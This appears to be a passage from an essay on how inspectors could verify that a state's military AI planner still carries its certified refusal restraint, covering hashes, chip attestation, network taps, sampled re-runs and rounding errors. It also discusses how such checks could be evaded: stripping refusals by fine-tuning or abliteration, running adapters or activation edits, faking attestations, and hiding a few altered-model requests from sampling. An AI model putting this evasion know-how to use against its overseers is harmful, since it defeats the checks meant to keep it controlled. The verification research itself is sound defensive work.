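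The state could blame routine updates, but the size of the change would help test that excuse. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal much less than malicious attacks did. A model that had stopped refusing altogether would therefore be difficult to explain that way, unless the state had trained it on harmless-looking examples chosen to weaken refusal.

The case for certificates is strongest when the restraint is lost by accident. A government that means to keep its promise isn't trying to outpace the inspector, so the inequality doesn't apply to it. If an update weakens the restraint, a monthly test finds the fault within a month, and the government has good reason to repair it. The remaining danger is that a crisis occurs before the fault is found and repaired.

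Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, disputed the claim about accidents, saying that Russian missiles launched by accident would automatically revert to their previous targets. After a power failure, a military computer system might similarly load an old backup from before the restraint was trained. An inspector could ask the operators to restart the system during the visit and then test whichever model loads.

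## Proposals for checking that the inspected model is the one running

Restarting a system during a visit shows only which model loads that day. Several researchers have therefore looked for checks that continue after the inspector leaves. Mittelsteadt, writing in 2021 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that an owner could change software immediately after an inspection. He proposed "sustained verification", tools that keep confirming that a system is still the one inspectors approved. If such tools worked, a certificate would remain valid for as long as the checks continued, instead of expiring after a day or two.

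### What a hash proves

The simplest of these tools is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become 64 characters under a standard method called SHA-256. The calculation is quick. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file or, in practice, find a second file with the same hash.

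An inspector can therefore keep a record of a model without learning any secrets. After testing the model, the inspector watches a computer hash its weights and keeps the 64-character result. The inspector can later have the weights hashed again and check whether the two results match. Mittelsteadt also imagined a device attached to the system that would periodically rehash the weights and broadcast the result.

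Matching hashes are very strong evidence that the file is the same, down to the last weight. If the hashes differ, the inspector knows only that something has changed, and can't tell from them whether the ministry taught its model about a new radar or removed the restraint. Hashing could still help enforce a rule that no model goes into service until inspectors have tested it and recorded its hash, but a ministry that updated its model every month would need a test every month.

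A hash of the weights file alone would miss changes in a model's behavior that come from outside the file. An operator can run the certified file with an adapter stored separately, or edit the model's activations as it runs. Instructions at the start of a conversation also affect refusals, and switching the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off can too.

The record therefore has to cover the whole running computation. Cankaya sets out one detailed plan for this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international agreement to halt or limit the development of powerful AI. Cankaya suggests that states register hashes of their models, the software around them and everything else they use to run them. These hashes would identify only files, so an inspector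 would also need evidence that those files produced the answers the planners received.

### Chips that report what they run

Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software loads there, the chip hashes it and signs the result with a secret key stored in the hardware, producing a report called an attestation. An inspector in another country can check the signature and compare the hash with the certified one. Scher and Thiergart propose using attestation to show that the model in service has the same code and weights as the one inspectors evaluated.

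Some of the technology for these checks is already on sale. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon offer sealed computing on some of their cloud machines, but not in the services through which customers query AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature. *Beyond Training* estimates that suppliers could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing equipment.

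That estimate concerns companies that answer to a regulator. A state under inspection has the chips in its own buildings, and it has laboratories and plenty of time to attack them. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work repeats their judgement that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It gives the example of chips that report their own location, whose reports an attacker could fake after extracting the secret key. Reports of which model is running could be faked in the same way.

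The inspecting state also has to trust whoever made the chip. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build an advanced chip that two rival states can both trust. By Cankaya's account, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on a similar problem and succeeded only with extremely simple electronics. Researchers have also shown that a chip can be sabotaged during manufacture in a way that is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

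### Recording the work and running it again

An inspector who can't rely on the chips can check the computing work instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confirming that a state has described its declared computing accurately from confirming that it has no undeclared computing. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

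Cankaya's working paper follows one request through a system built around taps. For a military planner, it would work like this:

1. An officer's request enters the data centre by cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A simple device on the cable hashes everything that passes, without interpreting any of it.
2. The device sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, gives the host state a copy of what went out, so the host can confirm that no secrets left with the hashes.
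3. The host keeps the original requests and answers, and a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. Later, perhaps weeks later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random.
5. The host feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data centre, with the model and settings it says it used.
6. Computers in the facility check that the data match the hashes, run the requests again and compare the results. Only a short verdict leaves.

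If an altered model wrote an answer, the certified model should fail to reproduce it. The host can't rewrite its records afterwards because the hashes are already off-site.

The sealed facility is the hardest part to agree on. Scher and Thiergart would re-run samples in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call a tall order. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly proposes a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya would put three small sets of computers in the facility, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. All three would do the same work, and a verdict would leave the facility only if they agreed. Each state would then need to trust only its own computers.

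*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method for finding which of two computers is wrong when they disagree. It works as long as at least one of them follows the protocol, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. A mathematical proof that the host used the certified weights could eventually replace the facility, but such proofs are still very slow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites timings for a model with 13 billion weights that would add up to about 41 days for one answer of 2,000 tokens.

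The taps are a smaller engineering problem. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. The design depends on physically monitoring the building to make sure that every cable to the outside passes through a tap. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the centre itself.

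Re-running can also help check updates. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which a supplier records hashes of intermediate results during fine-tuning, and the customer recalculates selected parts in a sealed area of a chip. Inspectors might use something similar to confirm that a new version of a planner came from training the certified one on the declared data. They would still have to test the new version, because training data that looks harmless can still weaken a restraint.

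### How many samples are enough

Suppose a share p of the answers come from an altered model, and inspectors pick k answers at random to re-run. The chance that they pick at least one from the altered model is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the altered model handles 1 percent of the work and the inspectors re-run 300 answers, this is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of samples needed hardly depends on the total amount of work, provided that total is much larger than the sample. Checking a data centre that answers a billion requests takes no more samples than checking one that answers a million. The share matters a great deal, as the table shows. The times in the table assume requests of 6,000 tokens, a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, and a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses the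 same request length and model size, and takes the length from data on commercial use.

| Share of answers from the altered model | Samples for a 95% chance of picking one | Computing time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 25 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 days |

The lower rows are the realistic ones for a planned attack, which might take a few dozen requests hidden among many about fuel and spare parts. If a state sent 50 requests out of a million to an altered model, a sample of 300 requests would have a 1.5 percent chance of including at least one of them.

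But a ministry's planning system is small by commercial standards. If officers made 10,000 requests a day, re-running all of them would take one chip about eight hours, or an eight-chip machine about an hour, provided the model fitted on it. Inspectors would not need to sample. The obstacle would be secrecy, because the ministry would have to put everything its planning staff wrote to the system into a room with another state's computers.

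Random sampling is much less likely to catch the removal of a restraint than the use of the altered model. A six-minute fine-tuning run on one chip takes about four millionths of a day's computing in a data centre with 1,000 chips. If inspectors checked 300 random moments of chip time from that day, they would have about a 1 in 800 chance of catching the run, so they would have to wait until the planners started using the altered model. A daily check might still meet Nitze's standard for an invasion, but probably not for a missile strike.

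### Rounding errors

All this assumes that an honest re-run gives the same answer as the original, but often it doesn't. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the word it rated most likely.

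A state caught using an altered model could therefore blame rounding. Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far an answer departs from what the certified model would have written. A model normally picks tokens partly at random, so both sides first agree on the seed that fixes the random choices. The inspector's computer then goes through the recorded answer and works out which token the certified model would have picked at each point. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The inspector averages the size of the discrepancies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a limit set from honest runs on approved machines.

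With at most 300 tokens of output, the test reliably detected a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. In one model, a slight change of settings was harder to detect when the honest runs came from two kinds of chip, because those runs differed more from each other.

These tests involved compression, wrong settings and simulated faults, and a removed restraint could be harder to detect. On requests about fuel and spare parts, an altered planner might write almost exactly what the original would. But the method easily detects compression, even though compression often does little harm to a model's abilities. Someone should test the method on an abliterated model, using only harmless requests. The checks in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* need less computation, but they can detect a substitute model only if its behaviour differs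 substantially from the intended model's.

Cankaya's better solution is to make the comparison exact. In experiments on Nvidia chips, the rounding was repeatable. Runs agreed to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, weights, division of the model among chips and number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Inspectors could then require a perfect match, and could compare the model's activations as well as its words. An altered model that happened to write the same answer would still have different activations, so it should fail the check.

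The method has gaps. A few programs add numbers in an order that varies, which made one model in the experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking, give inconsistent results. The experiments also tested models answering requests but not training, so an update would be harder to check bit for bit. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the rounding of four kinds of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors, so inspectors would not have to buy the host's hardware. So far it has reproduced a model with only 4 billion weights.

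### Prototypes and tests in 2026

Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

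Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post from the summer of 2026, describes two projects already under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' comparison method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The field most needs this kind of evidence, because testing a check only with cooperative users reveals little about how well it would work against a state. The post gives no results from either project.

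Amodo has also tested ways to prove that a machine's memory is empty, which could help rule out a second, undeclared model on the same computer. Its *Memory Wipes* estimates that a full wipe of one of Nvidia's newer GB200 machines would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write. Skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes, but an operator would normally keep a spare model on a disk.

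Cankaya's working paper is more optimistic than the earlier estimates. It proposes a system that states could aim to install in their existing data centres in weeks or months, using parts already on sale. But the paper is a draft on which Cankaya invites corrections, and its open questions include how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues had estimated the cost of only a demonstration of their tap, at roughly a few months' pay for a small team of engineers.

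Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues note that the value of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Removing a restraint takes only a few people, so this evidence would be weaker for a removed restraint than for a secret data centre with hundreds of staff.

Their technical proposals are also designed to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a military planner might run on a few dozen. A small installation is easier to check because it has fewer cables to tap and fewer records to review. But a treaty that exempted small installations, as many proposals do to avoid burdening ordinary users, would also exempt the planner.

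### When a check fails

A failed check doesn't by itself show what went wrong. In Cankaya's working paper, the clearest case is a missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, because the host has then failed the challenge outright. If the re-run gives a different result, the host may have used another model, misreported its settings, or had a technical fault. If the computers in the sealed facility produce different results from each other, the inspecting state may be at fault.

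If one honest re-run in 100,000 failed, inspectors who checked 10,000 requests a day would get a false alarm about every ten days. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them all would let a cheating host pass off real violations as faults. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. The parties would need to measure the normal fault rate before the treaty took effect and agree on what the host must disclose after each kind of failure.

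### Undeclared chips and weapons in the field

These checks cover only chips that the state has declared. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared chips out of their design, and an altered model on a hidden machine would produce no hashes for anyone to challenge. The checks could still make cheating harder, because planners would have to work on the hidden machine instead of the system they normally use.

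Weapons are harder to check than data centres. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. A drone has no guarded perimeter and no fixed cable to tap. It may be out of contact for hours, and regularly broadcasting a hash could give away its position.

Mittelsteadt, whose proposals are mainly about drones, suggests attaching a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic signals a processor gives off and raises an alarm if their pattern changes. In related research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that wear and radar jamming could disturb the readings. Fine-tuning may pose a more basic problem, because it can leave a model performing the same operations in the same order on slightly different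 numbers, so the pattern might hardly change.

Mittelsteadt also proposes a check that does not involve inspecting the model. The state would open only the drone's weapon-release system to inspectors, who would trace where its commands can come from. If a command to fire can come only from controls that a person operates, no AI on board can give it, however the AI was trained. This check would suit the promise that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made in November 2026, that AI should not launch major strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how they will keep it. The check would not help with a planning model, which writes plans for people to carry out.

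### Unchanged models with unsound restraints

All the comparisons are with the model that inspectors certified, so they are only as reliable as the original test. If inspectors mistakenly certified a model that gives harmful answers only to requests in a particular form, like some that Egler and colleagues audited, later matches would show only that the same flawed model was still running. MIRI warns that even if states can identify the model, the science of evaluation is at an early stage and AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them.

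A false briefing would also pass, because a re-run with the same briefing would produce the same invasion plan. But the host has to keep the briefing in its records, which gives inspectors another way to find the plan. Cankaya proposes that software in the sealed facility scan the sampled requests for forbidden uses, and rescan old records as the software improves. This would catch plans for aggression whether or not the model had any restraints.

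It would also require a ministry to let a rival's software read its war plans, on the assurance that only a verdict could be disclosed. The software would have to determine which side was the aggressor using documents the ministry had written.
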